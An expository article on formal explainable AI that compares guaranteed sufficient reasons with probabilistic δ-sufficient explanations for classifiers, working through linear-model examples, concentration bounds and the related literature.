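# Why an explanation that holds with high probability can be far smaller than one that always holds

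## What does it mean for some of the features to be enough for a decision?

A sufficient reason explains the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It is a set of the input's features whose values alone determine the class. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and would also reject every other application with the same income and number of missed payments. Then income and missed payments together are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Formal explainable AI, a branch of machine learning research, looks for explanations with mathematical guarantees such as this one. Guaranteeing that no change to the other features can alter the class tends to require many features. A weaker guarantee allows the class to change in a small share of cases, and may need far fewer.

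Most of the theory assumes binary features. A binary classifier M takes an instance x, a list of d values that are each 0 or 1, and returns class 0 or 1. M can be a neural network, a decision tree or a table of probabilities, because only the map from inputs to classes matters. The numeric inputs of many models can also be reduced to a finite number of values. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree that tests age and body mass index. The path through the tree depends only on which interval each number falls in, so three age bands and four body-mass bands can replace the raw numbers.

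To explain why M put x in its class, we fix some of the features at their values in x and leave the rest open. A completion is any instance that agrees with x on the fixed features. If k binary features are unfixed, there are 2^k completions, including x itself.

A university admissions model from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, is small enough to check by eye. It has four yes/no features: whether the student has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam, and has good grades. The model admits a student for whom all four answers are yes. Now fix work experience and good grades and leave the other two open. There are four completions, and the model admits all four, so these two features are a sufficient reason for the admission. In symbols, with S for the set of fixed features and z_S = x_S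 to mean that z and x agree on S, the set S is a sufficient reason for x when

$$M(z) = M(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in \{0,1\}^d \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

Work experience alone does not pass this test. Of the eight possible students who have it, the model admits five and rejects three. But five in eight is still a number one can report, and the probabilistic definition does so. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, the set S is a δ-sufficient reason for x when

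$$\Pr_{z}\left[\,M(z) = M(x) \mid z_S = x_S\,\right] \ge \delta.$$

Work experience is therefore a 5/8-sufficient reason for admitting this student. Unlike a sufficient reason, which must guarantee the same decision for every completion, a δ-sufficient reason only requires that a random completion give the same decision with probability at least δ.

A random completion has to be drawn from some distribution, usually the uniform one, in which each unfixed feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probability in the definition is then the fraction of completions that get the same class as x. A product distribution is slightly more general, in that the unfixed features are still independent but each has its own probability of being 1. Under the uniform distribution, every completion has positive probability, so the two definitions coincide at δ = 1. When δ is below 1, a δ-sufficient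 reason may have exceptions, as long as they make up at most 1 − δ of the completions.

### One pair of ideas, many names

Several groups reached these definitions from different directions, and the literature still carries all of their vocabularies.

The version with a guarantee comes from logic. Shih and colleagues called it a prime implicant explanation, or PI-explanation. A prime implicant of a Boolean formula is a combination of values that guarantees the formula is true, but no longer does if any of them is dropped. Later the same year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same object through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the model's prediction, and the hypotheses are the feature values of the instance. Their approach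 covers any model that can be written as a set of logical or arithmetic constraints, including neural networks. "Abductive explanation" is still the common term in that line of research. The name "sufficient reason" comes from Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, applied the complexity theory term "certificate" to classifiers.

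The probabilistic version is at least as old. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed explaining a prediction by identifying what leaves it unchanged, and they were concerned with whether people could predict a model's behavior accurately. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gave the idea its best-known form. An anchor is a rule that holds for the instance and under which the model's prediction stays the same with probability at least τ, which they set to 0.95. In their running example, a sentiment model labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive. The words "not" and "bad" form an anchor because the model almost always predicts "positive" when one keeps those two words and swaps the others for similar words of the same part of speech.

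That swapping procedure distinguishes anchors from the δ-sufficient reasons defined above, because it draws the random completions from a distribution of plausible variations on the instance instead of by coin tosses. The symbol δ also has a different meaning in the anchors paper, where it is the chance that the search returns a rule that misses the target τ. Shih and colleagues described an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation. They also connected both to the same-decision probability, which Darwiche and Choi proposed in 2010. This is the probability, given the features observed so far, that the decision will stand once the remaining ones are observed, and it is always 1 for a PI-explanation.

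Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, stated the definition with the uniform distribution and called a qualifying set δ-relevant. The journal version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021), gives two reasons for not requiring an explanation to always hold. The first is that practical methods for finding important features were already estimating such probabilities by random sampling, and theory lagged behind. The second is that images are vulnerable to adversarial patches, which are small regions altered to change a classifier's output and which often work anywhere in the image. An explanation that must hold for every completion has to rule out all such patches, so it has to cover much of the image, even if the object that led to the classification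 is small.

Blanc and colleagues call a set of features an ε-error certificate if the class changes with probability at most ε, which makes it a δ-sufficient reason with δ = 1 − ε. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call such sets probabilistic abductive explanations and allow features with more than two values. In one of their examples, a decision tree has three features. Two of them together guarantee the class, and one of those two alone gives that class in 15 of 16 completions.

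### Smallest, and impossible to shorten

The full list of feature values is always a sufficient reason for the classification, but it explains nothing. People want a short sufficient reason, and they usually measure its size by the number of features it fixes. Ignatiev and colleagues equate the quality of an explanation with this number. However, "shortest" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

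A sufficient reason is minimum if no other sufficient reason for the same instance has fewer features. It is subset-minimal if none of its own proper subsets is a sufficient reason, so that one cannot shorten it by deleting anything. The student with four yeses has three subset-minimal sufficient reasons:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first application and the exam
- first application, the exam and good grades

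Only the pair is of minimum size. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell Republicans from Democrats in the US House of Representatives using 16 key votes. For one Republican, they found 30 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, and the two shortest each fix nine votes. Across all the model's decisions, the lengths range from 9 to 13 votes.

A subset-minimal sufficient reason can be much larger still than the smallest one. Blanc and colleagues point out that a classifier with d features can have a sufficient reason of size 1 alongside subset-minimal ones of size d − 1. For example, suppose the output is 1 if feature 1 is 1, or if all the other features are 1, and take the instance in which every feature is 1. Feature 1 alone is enough. The other d − 1 features are also enough together, but not if any of them is dropped. Someone who had that second set and then found a one-feature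 explanation at δ = 0.99 might attribute the large reduction in size to the probabilistic relaxation, even though a one-feature explanation with a full guarantee already existed. A fair measure of how much the relaxation reduces explanation size has to compare the smallest explanation that holds with high probability to the smallest one that always holds.

Usage also varies on whether a sufficient set of features must be minimal. Darwiche and Hirth build subset-minimality into their definition of a sufficient reason, and Izza and colleagues call a set that guarantees the decision but may contain superfluous features a "weak" abductive explanation. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, leave minimality out of the definition and add it as a separate condition.

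Subset-minimality also has to be checked differently when δ is below 1. If a set of features guarantees the class, so does any larger set containing it, because fixing another feature only removes completions, and all of them already have that class. A sufficient reason is therefore subset-minimal if deleting any single feature loses the guarantee. But when the probability is below 1, fixing another feature can lower it. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) constructs a tree with three features and an instance for which the probability of the class is at least 5/8 with no features fixed, less than 5/8 with any two fixed, and 1 with all three fixed. At δ = 5/8, deleting any single feature from the full set takes the probability below the threshold, yet the full set is not subset-minimal, because the empty set meets the threshold.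 Izza and colleagues call a set that passes the single-deletion test locally minimal, to distinguish it from a subset-minimal one.

### A linear model worked by hand

A linear model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are 1, and outputs class 1 if the sum reaches a threshold t. Otherwise it outputs class 0. Subercaseaux and colleagues use one with five features:

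- weights w = (5, 1, −3, 2, −1)
- threshold t = 5
- instance x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1)

The weighted sum at x is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so x is in class 1. The margin, which is the distance from this sum to the threshold, is 1.

Some feature values in x help it reach class 1 and others hold it back. The score of a feature puts a number on this:

$$s_i = w_i\,(2x_i - 1)\,(2M(x) - 1).$$

Each bracket is either +1 or −1. For an instance in class 1, the score is how much the weighted sum would fall if that feature flipped. For an instance in class 0, the last bracket reverses the sign, so a positive score still means that the feature's value supports the class x received. The five scores here are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Feature 3 has a positive score even though its weight is −3, because its value in x is 0 and the model therefore does not subtract the 3.

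With no features fixed, there are 32 completions. If feature 1 is 0, the sum is at most 1 + 2 = 3, so all 16 of those completions are in class 0. If feature 1 is 1, a completion is in class 1 as long as the other four features don't bring the sum below 5. When feature 3 is 0, this holds in seven of the eight cases, all except the one where features 2 and 4 are 0 and feature 5 is 1. When feature 3 is 1, it holds in one case, where features 2 and 4 are 1 and feature 5 is 0. So 8 of the 32 completions are in class 1. The table below continues the count, each time fixing the remaining feature with the highest score.

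| Fixed features | Score of the feature just added | Completions in class 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 8 of 32 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 of 16 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 7 of 8 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Features 1, 3 and 4 are a sufficient reason. The unfixed features 2 and 5 both have negative scores, so x already has the worse value in each, and no completion can have a lower sum than x. The margin is 1, and features 1, 3 and 4 have scores of 5, 3 and 2, so flipping any one of them pushes the sum below the threshold. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain all three, so none can be smaller.

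Fixing two features can come close to guaranteeing the decision. Subercaseaux and colleagues list all ten pairs. The best is {1, 3}, which gives the decision with probability 7/8, followed by {1, 4} at 5/8. The worst is {2, 5}, at 1/8. Fixing an extra feature can also lower the probability, even in a linear model. Feature 1 alone gives 1/2, but features 1 and 2 together give 3/8, because feature 2's value counts against the decision.

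So the minimum size depends on δ. One feature is enough for δ = 1/2 and two for δ = 7/8, but any δ above 7/8 requires three, as many as an explanation that always holds. At the confidence levels people usually want, such as 0.95, allowing exceptions therefore doesn't make the explanation smaller in this model.

That is partly because the model is so small. With two features fixed, there are only eight completions, so a single exception lowers the probability by an eighth. One exception is tolerable at δ = 0.999999 only if there are at least a million completions, which requires at least 20 unfixed binary features. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a larger linear model, with 1,000 features, in which fixing one feature is enough at δ = 0.999999, but guaranteeing the decision requires fixing 251.

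## How can one feature replace 251 in a linear model?

The 1,000-feature model from Subercaseaux and colleagues has one heavy feature and 999 light ones:

- weights w = (1000, 1, 1, ..., 1)
- threshold t = 1250
- instance x = (1, 1, 1, ..., 1)

The model works like a shareholder vote. One shareholder has 1,000 shares, 999 others have one share each, and a motion passes with 1,250 shares in favor. In the instance x, everybody votes yes, so the weighted sum is 1000 + 999 = 1999 and x is in class 1 with a margin of 749. Each feature's score equals its weight because all values are 1 and all weights are positive.

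### Why a guarantee takes 251 features

Every sufficient reason has to include feature 1. If feature 1 is free, it can be 0, and then the other 999 features add up to at most 999, which is less than 1250.

Feature 1 does not guarantee the class on its own, because the sum is only 1000 when all the light features are 0. Fixing k light features as well raises this lowest possible sum to 1000 + k, which reaches 1250 when k is 250. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has 251 features, namely feature 1 and any 250 of the others.

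A set with feature 1 and more than 250 light features remains sufficient after some light features are removed, so every subset-minimal sufficient reason also has exactly 251 features. It is therefore fair to compare any of them with a one-feature explanation.

An explanation with 251 parts is of little use to a person. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological research in which people could hold about seven items in short-term memory and handle only four or five interacting variables. In the paper's invented example of a loan applicant, six conditions, such as income, debt ratio and length of employment, guarantee approval, while two of them are enough to secure it with an error of 2%. The reduction in the 1,000-feature model is much larger, from 251 features to one, with a much smaller error.

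### How often feature 1 fails on its own

Suppose we fix only feature 1. Under the uniform distribution, each of the 999 light features is then independently 1 with probability 1/2. A completion is in class 1 if at least 250 of them are 1, and on average 499.5 are. Feature 1 fails as an explanation only when fewer than 250 are.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely this is. For n independent fair coins, let Y be the number that come up 1. Then for any Δ > 0,

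$$\Pr\left[\,Y \le \tfrac{n}{2} - \Delta\,\right] \le e^{-2\Delta^2/n}.$$

Here n is 999, and failure means that Y is at most 249, which is 250.5 below the average. The exponent is −2 × 250.5² / 999, or about −125.6, so the probability of failure is below 10^−54.

The proof is short, and Har-Peled (2024), in *Concentration of Random Variables*, gives it for fair coins in four steps:

1. Recode each coin as +1 or −1 and let Z be the sum. A count that is Δ away from its average puts Z at a distance of a = 2Δ from 0. By symmetry, it is enough to bound the chance that Z is at least a.
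2. Take any λ > 0 and look at e^{λZ}. The coins are independent, so the average of this quantity is the product of n identical factors, (e^λ + e^{−λ})/2. Each factor is at most e^{λ²/2}, which makes the average at most e^{nλ²/2}.
3. A positive random quantity is r or more times its average with probability at most 1/r. It follows that Z is at least a with probability at most e^{nλ²/2 − λa}.
4. The best choice of λ is a/n, which gives e^{−a²/2n}. Substituting a = 2Δ gives the inequality.

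The second step relies on independence. Without it, the average of the product may not equal the product of the averages, and the bound can fail badly.

Adding up the binomial probabilities gives a failure probability of about 3 × 10^−59, so even Hoeffding's inequality overstates it by a factor of several thousand. In their own calculation, in an appendix, Subercaseaux and colleagues correctly give the mean as 999/2 but then use 445, and they print 10^14 where they need 10^−14. They also use a weaker inequality than Hoeffding's. With the correct mean, that inequality still gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^−18 on the failure probability, so their conclusion that feature 1 is a 0.999999-sufficient reason holds by a wide margin.

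With no features fixed, the model outputs each class with probability almost exactly 0.5, because the output depends almost entirely on whether feature 1 is 1. Fixing feature 1 alone is therefore enough for every δ from 0.5 to 1 − 10^−54, so the minimum size over that range is 1. The other 250 features are needed only to rule out the few remaining exceptions. If we fix feature 1 and 249 light features, just one of the about 6 × 10^225 completions is still in class 0, the one in which the remaining 750 features are all 0. Fixing a 251st feature rules out that completion.

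Random testing would almost certainly never find an exception to feature 1. A computer that had tried a billion random completions every second since the Big Bang would have about a 10^−32 chance of having found one. But anyone who knows the weights can construct one immediately by setting all the light features to 0.

### The worst sum and the usual sum

In any linear model, if we fix the features in a set S for an instance in class 1, each free feature that flips lowers the weighted sum by its score. A completion therefore stays in class 1 as long as the total fall is no more than the margin. Both definitions depend on this total fall, but in different ways.

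The worst completion flips every free feature that has a positive score and no others. So S is a sufficient reason exactly when

$$\sum_{i \notin S,\; s_i > 0} s_i \;\le\; \text{margin}.$$

A random completion flips each free feature with probability 1/2. Its total fall has

$$\text{mean } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \notin S} s_i \qquad \text{and standard deviation } \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{i \notin S} s_i^2}.$$

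When there are many free features and none dominates, the total fall is nearly always within a few standard deviations of its mean. Roughly speaking, S is then a δ-sufficient reason if the margin covers the mean plus a few standard deviations, about 2.3 for δ = 0.99 and 4.75 for δ = 0.999999.

With feature 1 fixed in the 1,000-feature model, the worst fall is 999, which is more than the margin of 749. A random fall averages 499.5 with a standard deviation of √999/2, or about 15.8, so the margin is almost 16 standard deviations above the mean.

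The standard deviation is so small because the light features mostly cancel out. The sum is far from its mean only when a large majority of the independent coins land the same way. *Concentration Inequalities, Scalar and Matrix Versions*, a set of lecture notes, states that a sum of n independent terms that each average zero can be as large as order n but is very likely to be of order √n. An explanation that always holds has to allow for a sum of order n, while one that holds with high probability only has to allow for order √n. With 999 coins, the sum could differ from its mean by about 500, but it seldom differs by more than 50.

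Feature 1 is worth 1,000, and nothing cancels out its effect. If it is left free, then half the time its value changes and the score drops by more than the whole margin. This is why the short explanation has to contain feature 1 and can omit everything else.

The calculation also assumes that each light feature is 1 with probability 0.5. If that probability were 0.2, about 200 of the light features would be 1 in a typical completion, and feature 1 alone would nearly always fail.

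### Larger models and other thresholds

The same construction works for any number of features. Let d be divisible by 4, and take

$$w = (d, 1, \dots, 1), \qquad t = \tfrac{5}{4}d, \qquad x = (1, \dots, 1).$$

Setting d = 1000 gives the original example. A guarantee requires feature 1 and d/4 light features, or d/4 + 1 in total. Feature 1 alone fails when fewer than d/4 of d − 1 fair coins come up 1, which has probability below e^{−d/8} by Hoeffding's inequality. An exercise in *High-Dimensional Probability for Data Science* gives the symmetric bound on the probability that at least three quarters of N coin tosses are heads.

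The guaranteed explanation grows in proportion to d, while the one-feature explanation stays the same length and becomes more reliable. At d = 112, the guaranteed explanation needs 29 features, and the bound on the one-feature explanation's probability of failure is under one in a million. At d = 10,000, the guaranteed explanation needs 2,501 features, and the one-feature explanation fails with probability below 10^−542. No fixed ratio between the two sizes holds for all linear models, even at δ = 0.999999. In nonlinear classifiers the contrast can be more extreme for a given d. Blanc and colleagues remark that one feature can have an error of 0.01 when only the full list of d features gives a guarantee.

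The example works for a range of thresholds. With d fixed at 1000, feature 1 alone is a 0.999999-sufficient reason at any whole-number threshold from 1001 to 1420. Over that range, the smallest guaranteed explanation grows from 2 features to 421, because each extra point on the threshold requires one more light feature.

Above that range, the one-feature explanation quickly becomes unreliable. At a threshold of 1500, feature 1 gives class 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and by 1580 the probability is less than one in a million. The probability falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over about 160 points, or ten standard deviations. The guaranteed explanation grows by one feature each time the threshold rises by one, reaching 1,000 features at a threshold of 1999.

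### Is the all-ones instance unusual?

The same large gap appears in any instance where feature 1 is 1 and at least 250 of the light features are 1, not only in the instance where all 1,000 features are 1. Every such instance is in class 1, and the same argument applies. A sufficient reason must include feature 1, and the worst completion reaches the threshold only if we also fix at least 250 light features whose value is 1, so the smallest sufficient reason again has 251 features. Fixing only feature 1 at 1 also gives class 1 with the same probability as before, because it leaves the same set of completions whichever instance we start from.

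Among instances where feature 1 is 1, all but about 3 in 10^59 are of this kind. The rest have fewer than 250 light features at 1 and are in class 0. They also need long explanations, because guaranteeing class 0 when feature 1 is 1 requires fixing 750 light features at 0.

When feature 1 is 0, the sum cannot exceed 999, so the instance is in class 0 whatever its other features are. Feature 1 is then a sufficient reason by itself, and the gap appears only when feature 1 is 1. For half of all inputs the smallest guaranteed explanation has one feature, and for practically all of the other half it has 251. Blanc and colleagues measure a classifier's complexity by the average size of its smallest certificates over all inputs. For this model the average is about 126. If the explanations may fail once in a million completions, the average drops to about 1.

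Consider a much simpler linear model that outputs the value of feature 1. It disagrees with the 1,000-feature model only when feature 1 is 1 and fewer than 250 of the light features are, which happens for about 2 in 10^59 inputs, so no random test could tell the two models apart. Feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason for every decision of the simpler model, while the smallest guaranteed explanation for the same instance in the 1,000-feature model has 251 features. The size of a guaranteed explanation can therefore depend entirely on inputs that practically never occur, at least if inputs are uniformly random. A δ-sufficient reason is much less sensitive to such differences, because changing the model on a tiny share of the completions changes the probability by at most that share.

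In nearly all cases the model just copies feature 1, so the list of 251 features is also less informative than it looks. A reader could wrongly conclude from it that the model's decision usually depends on hundreds of features.

### Explanations with rivals

Any 250 of the 999 light features will complete a minimum sufficient reason for the all-ones instance. The number of ways to choose them is

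$$\binom{999}{250} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{242}.$$

Two of these explanations picked at random share feature 1 and, on average, about 63 of their 250 light features. A user who receives only one explanation cannot tell from it that feature 1 appears in all of them and that each light feature appears in only a quarter.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute one such explanation for a linear classifier in log-linear time, which is little more than the time needed to sort the features. It also shows how to list the alternatives with only a polynomial wait between each and the next. But this list is so long that, even at a billion explanations per second, completing it would take more than 10^233 seconds.

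Instances with fewer light features at 1 have fewer minimum sufficient reasons. A typical instance has about 500 light features at 1, and a minimum sufficient reason uses 250 of them, so there are still around 10^149 such reasons.

At δ = 0.999999, feature 1 is the only minimum explanation. It meets the threshold on its own, while any other single feature leaves the output close to a coin toss. The example combines a lower δ with a heavy feature, so it doesn't show which of the two makes the minimum explanation unique.

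### A vote without a heavy feature

A plain majority vote, in which all 1,000 features have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 500, separates the two. For the same instance as before, with every feature at 1, the margin is 500 and every score is 1, so only the number of fixed features matters. A guarantee requires fixing 500 of them, because the free features could all be 0.

Now fix k features and let the others vary. A random fall averages (1000 − k)/2, which is k/2 less than the margin, and has a standard deviation of √(1000 − k)/2. Measured in standard deviations, the room to spare is

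$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{1000-k}}.$$

For δ = 0.99 this has to be about 2.3, which means fixing about 70 features. For δ = 0.999999 it has to be about 4.75, which means fixing about 140. The explanation is considerably smaller, but 70 features is still a long explanation. There are also more than 10^100 such sets of 70, with no reason to prefer one to another. Lowering δ shortens the explanation here without making it any less arbitrary. The first model had a unique answer because of its heavy feature.

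Fixing a feature also affects the two models differently. In the first, fixing feature 1 raises the probability from 1/2 to almost 1. In the majority vote, the probability starts at 0.513, and fixing one feature raises it to 0.525. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that in this kind of vote, with n features free, fixing one more adds at most 1/√n to the probability. When n is close to 1,000, that is about 0.03, so an explanation with only a handful of features could not get near 0.99.

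For general d and a threshold of d/2, the number of features needed at a fixed δ below 1 grows like √d, while an explanation that always holds needs d/2 features. The table compares both models at δ = 0.999999.

| Number of features d | Majority vote, δ = 0.999999 | Majority vote, guaranteed | One heavy feature, δ = 0.999999 | One heavy feature, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 50 | 1 | 26 |
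| 1,000 | about 140 | 500 | 1 | 251 |
| 10,000 | about 460 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,501 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4,740 | 500,000 | 1 | 250,001 |

With 100 voters, accepting a one-in-a-million risk shortens the explanation by only a little more than a quarter. With a million voters, it makes the explanation about 105 times shorter, but still thousands of features long.

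## How large can the difference in size become, and when does it vanish?

Subercaseaux and colleagues use the model with one heavy feature to illustrate that a probabilistic explanation can be "arbitrarily smaller" than a guaranteed one. The calculation has an exponential in it, but whether "exponentially smaller" would be accurate depends on what one counts.

### What is exponential and what is not

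The word "exponentially" is too weak to describe the difference in size in the heavy-feature model. If one size is at most exponentially smaller than another, the small size bounds the large one. For instance, a small size of 10 might mean a large size of at most 2^10. In the heavy-feature model, the small size is 1 for every d while the large size keeps growing with d, so no function of the small size bounds the large one.

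No explanation has more than d features, so a guaranteed explanation is at most d times as long as a nonempty probabilistic one. In the heavy-feature model, the ratio is d/4 + 1, which grows only linearly in d.

The probability that the short explanation fails shrinks exponentially with the number of features, d. It is below e^{−d/8}, a bound that falls by a factor of ten for about every 18 extra features.

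An explanation that fixes k of the d features covers 2^{d−k} inputs, so the number covered doubles with each feature removed. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, give this greater coverage as a reason to want small certificates. With d = 1000, feature 1 alone covers 2^250 (about 10^75) times as many inputs as any of the 251-feature explanations.

### One feature against all of them

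The heavy-feature model needs about a quarter of its features for a guarantee. The more extreme contrast that Blanc and colleagues mention, one feature with an error of 0.01 against all d for a guarantee, is easy to construct:

$$f(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if exactly one of } z_2,\dots,z_d \text{ is } 0 \text{ and every other feature is } 1,\\ z_1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This model outputs the value of feature 1, except on d − 1 exceptional inputs. Let x be the instance with every feature at 1, which is in class 1. Changing feature 1 to 0 changes the class, and so does changing any other single feature to 0, because that produces one of the exceptional inputs. An explanation that always holds must therefore fix all d features.

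The sensitivity at x is the number of features that each change the class when flipped alone. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) note in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that a guaranteed explanation must contain at least that many features. Here the sensitivity is d, its largest possible value.

Fixing only feature 1 leaves 2^{d−1} completions, and d − 1 of them are exceptions. The probability of failure is

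$$\frac{d-1}{2^{d-1}},$$

which is 10/1024, or 0.0098, at d = 11. It drops below one in a million at d = 26.

However, the all-ones instance is the only one with this extreme gap. If feature 1 is 1 and at least two other features are 0, then feature 1 and two of those zeros are a sufficient reason, because no exceptional input has two zeros. Nearly all instances with feature 1 at 1 therefore need three features, while instances with feature 1 at 0 need only one, so the average number needed over all instances is about 2.

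With a messier function, the gap is nearly as large at almost every instance. Suppose a model has 1,000 binary features, and we mark a random 1% of the 2^999 possible settings of features 2 to 1000. The model outputs feature 1 at unmarked settings and the opposite of feature 1 at marked ones. At any unmarked instance, an explanation using only feature 1 is wrong with probability about 0.01.

A guarantee must fix feature 1 and can free other features only if no combination of their values produces a marked setting. With 13 features free, there are 8,191 completions besides x, and the chance that none of them is marked is 0.99^8191, or about 2 × 10^−36. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the 13 features, so the chance that at least one choice works is less than one in a million. Almost every unmarked instance therefore needs at least 988 of its 1,000 features for a guarantee.

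### A ceiling for linear models

A linear model cannot behave like this at the all-ones instances considered so far. In those instances no feature counts against the class that x received, so every score is zero or positive. Suppose no score is negative, the distribution is uniform, and some set of k features is a δ-sufficient reason for a δ above 1/2. Then also fixing half of the remaining d − k features, rounded up, is enough to guarantee the class.

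To see why, let T be the total score of the free features and take x to be in class 1. (Class 0 differs only in how ties count.)

1. A random completion flips each free feature with probability 1/2. If flipping some of the features lowers the weighted sum by L, then flipping exactly the others lowers it by T − L, and the two completions are equally likely. The fall is therefore distributed symmetrically about T/2.
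2. If the margin were smaller than T/2, at least half of the completions would fall by more than the margin and leave the class. But more than half of them stay, so the margin is at least T/2.
3. Now fix the half of the free features with the highest scores. The scores of the rest add up to at most T/2, which the margin covers. Even the worst completion stays in class 1.

The majority vote with 1,000 equally weighted features reaches this limit exactly, because its output has probability above 1/2 with no features fixed, while guaranteeing that output requires fixing 500 features.

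For the heavy-feature model with d = 1000, the ceiling is 501, and the threshold of 1250 gives a guaranteed size of 251. A threshold of 1499 raises the guaranteed size to 500, but feature 1 then gives class 1 with a probability of only about 0.525. In larger models, the guaranteed size can be close to the ceiling while feature 1 remains reliable. With a million features, a suitable threshold makes feature 1 enough for δ = 0.999999, while a guarantee takes about 497,600 features.

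The ceiling no longer holds if some of the free features hurt the class. Consider this model:

- weights: one of 20,000, twenty of 500 and a thousand of 1
- threshold t = 21,000
- instance x: the twenty medium features are 0, and all the others are 1

In the shareholder vote, the twenty medium shareholders vote no and everybody else votes yes. The weighted sum at x is exactly 21,000, so the margin is 0. Flipping any of the 1,001 features that are 1 would take the sum below the threshold. A guarantee must therefore fix all 1,001 of the 1,021 features that are 1, where the ceiling would have been 511.

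Now fix only the heavy feature. The other features have to contribute 1,000, and two medium features at 1 do so by themselves. The explanation fails only if all twenty medium features are 0 and at least one light feature is 0, or if exactly one medium feature is 1 and fewer than 500 light ones are. The probability of this is about

$$\frac{1 + 20 \times 0.487}{2^{20}},$$

or 1 in 98,000. With 24 medium features instead of twenty, it is below one in a million.

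Flipping a medium feature raises the sum, so a random completion with the heavy feature fixed has a sum that is on average 4,500 points above that of x. The class is therefore very likely to hold even though x has no margin. The proof breaks down at the third step. Fixing the 510 free features with the highest scores leaves 490 light features and the twenty medium ones free. Their scores add up to −9,510, which is below T/2 as the proof requires. But the worst completion flips only the light features, which lowers the sum by 490, more than the margin of 0.

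But x is very unusual, since a random input matches it on the 1,020 lighter features with probability 2^−1020. In any linear model, fixing all the features that push toward x's class is enough for a guarantee, because changing the others can't move the score away from that class. In a random input, each feature with a nonzero weight is equally likely to push toward either class, so only about half of the features help. With 1,000 features, fewer than one instance in a million has more than 580 that help. A linear model can therefore need nearly all its features for a guarantee, but only at instances that practically never occur under the uniform distribution.

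### A small change in δ can multiply the size

So far the comparison has been between a high probability and certainty. The size can also jump between two probabilities that are both below 1. Wäldchen and colleagues compare the relationship between δ and size to the rate-distortion trade-off in data compression, where a more faithful copy generally takes more bits. A proposition by Subercaseaux and colleagues shows how steep this trade-off can be for linear models. Write Min(δ) for the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, any ε > 0 with δ + ε ≤ 1, and any γ > 0, there are linear models and instances for which

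$$\frac{\text{Min}(\delta+\varepsilon)}{\text{Min}(\delta)} = \Omega\!\left(d^{\frac12-\gamma}\right).$$

The right-hand side means that the ratio grows at least as fast as a constant times d^{1/2−γ}.

In the proof's model, feature 1 has weight 1, the other n features each have weight 1/m, and the threshold is 2. Every feature of x is 1. This is the shareholder vote in different units. With feature 1 fixed, a completion is in class 1 if at least m of the other n features are 1.

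Raising m by one lowers the probability of this by at most 1/√n. For large n, some m therefore puts the probability between δ and δ + ε/2, and feature 1 alone is enough for δ. To reach δ + ε, the probability must rise by at least ε/2. As in the majority vote, each additional fixed feature adds at most about 1/√n, so this takes at least about (ε/2)√n more features. For a fixed ε, the ratio can therefore grow like √d itself, so the γ in the statement is not needed.

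Take n = 10,000 and m = 5,000, which puts the threshold right at the average number of light features at 1:

| δ | Features in the smallest explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | about 68 |
| 0.95 | about 164 |
| 0.99 | about 230 |
| 0.999999 | about 465 |
| 1 | 5,001 |

Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the explanation about 164 times longer. Removing the last one-in-a-million chance of failure then takes more than 4,500 additional features, far more than were needed up to that point.

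A small change in δ has a noticeable effect only in very large models. Raising δ from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the explanation's size from 1 to 3 in this model, but from 1 to 51 when n = 4,000,000 and m = 2,000,000.

### When allowing exceptions saves nothing

Some models have no gap for any δ above 1/2, such as AND, which outputs 1 only if every feature is 1. At the all-ones instance, if u features are left free, the output is 1 with probability 2^−u. One free feature already lowers the probability to 1/2, so any explanation with δ above 1/2 must include all d features, just as an explanation that always holds must. AND is a linear model, with weights of 1 and a threshold of d, so linearity alone does not ensure short probabilistic explanations, even with a thousand features.

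Another is parity, which outputs 1 if the number of features at 1 is odd. Combining any yes/no value with an independent fair coin by "exclusive or" gives a fair coin, a general fact that Wäldchen and colleagues use in one of their proofs. So leaving even one feature free makes the output of parity a coin toss, whatever the other features are. Unlike AND, parity behaves this way at every instance. Explanations with no gap can also be short. If the output is the parity of two of the d features, those two guarantee it, and any set missing at least one of them gives the output with probability only 1/2.

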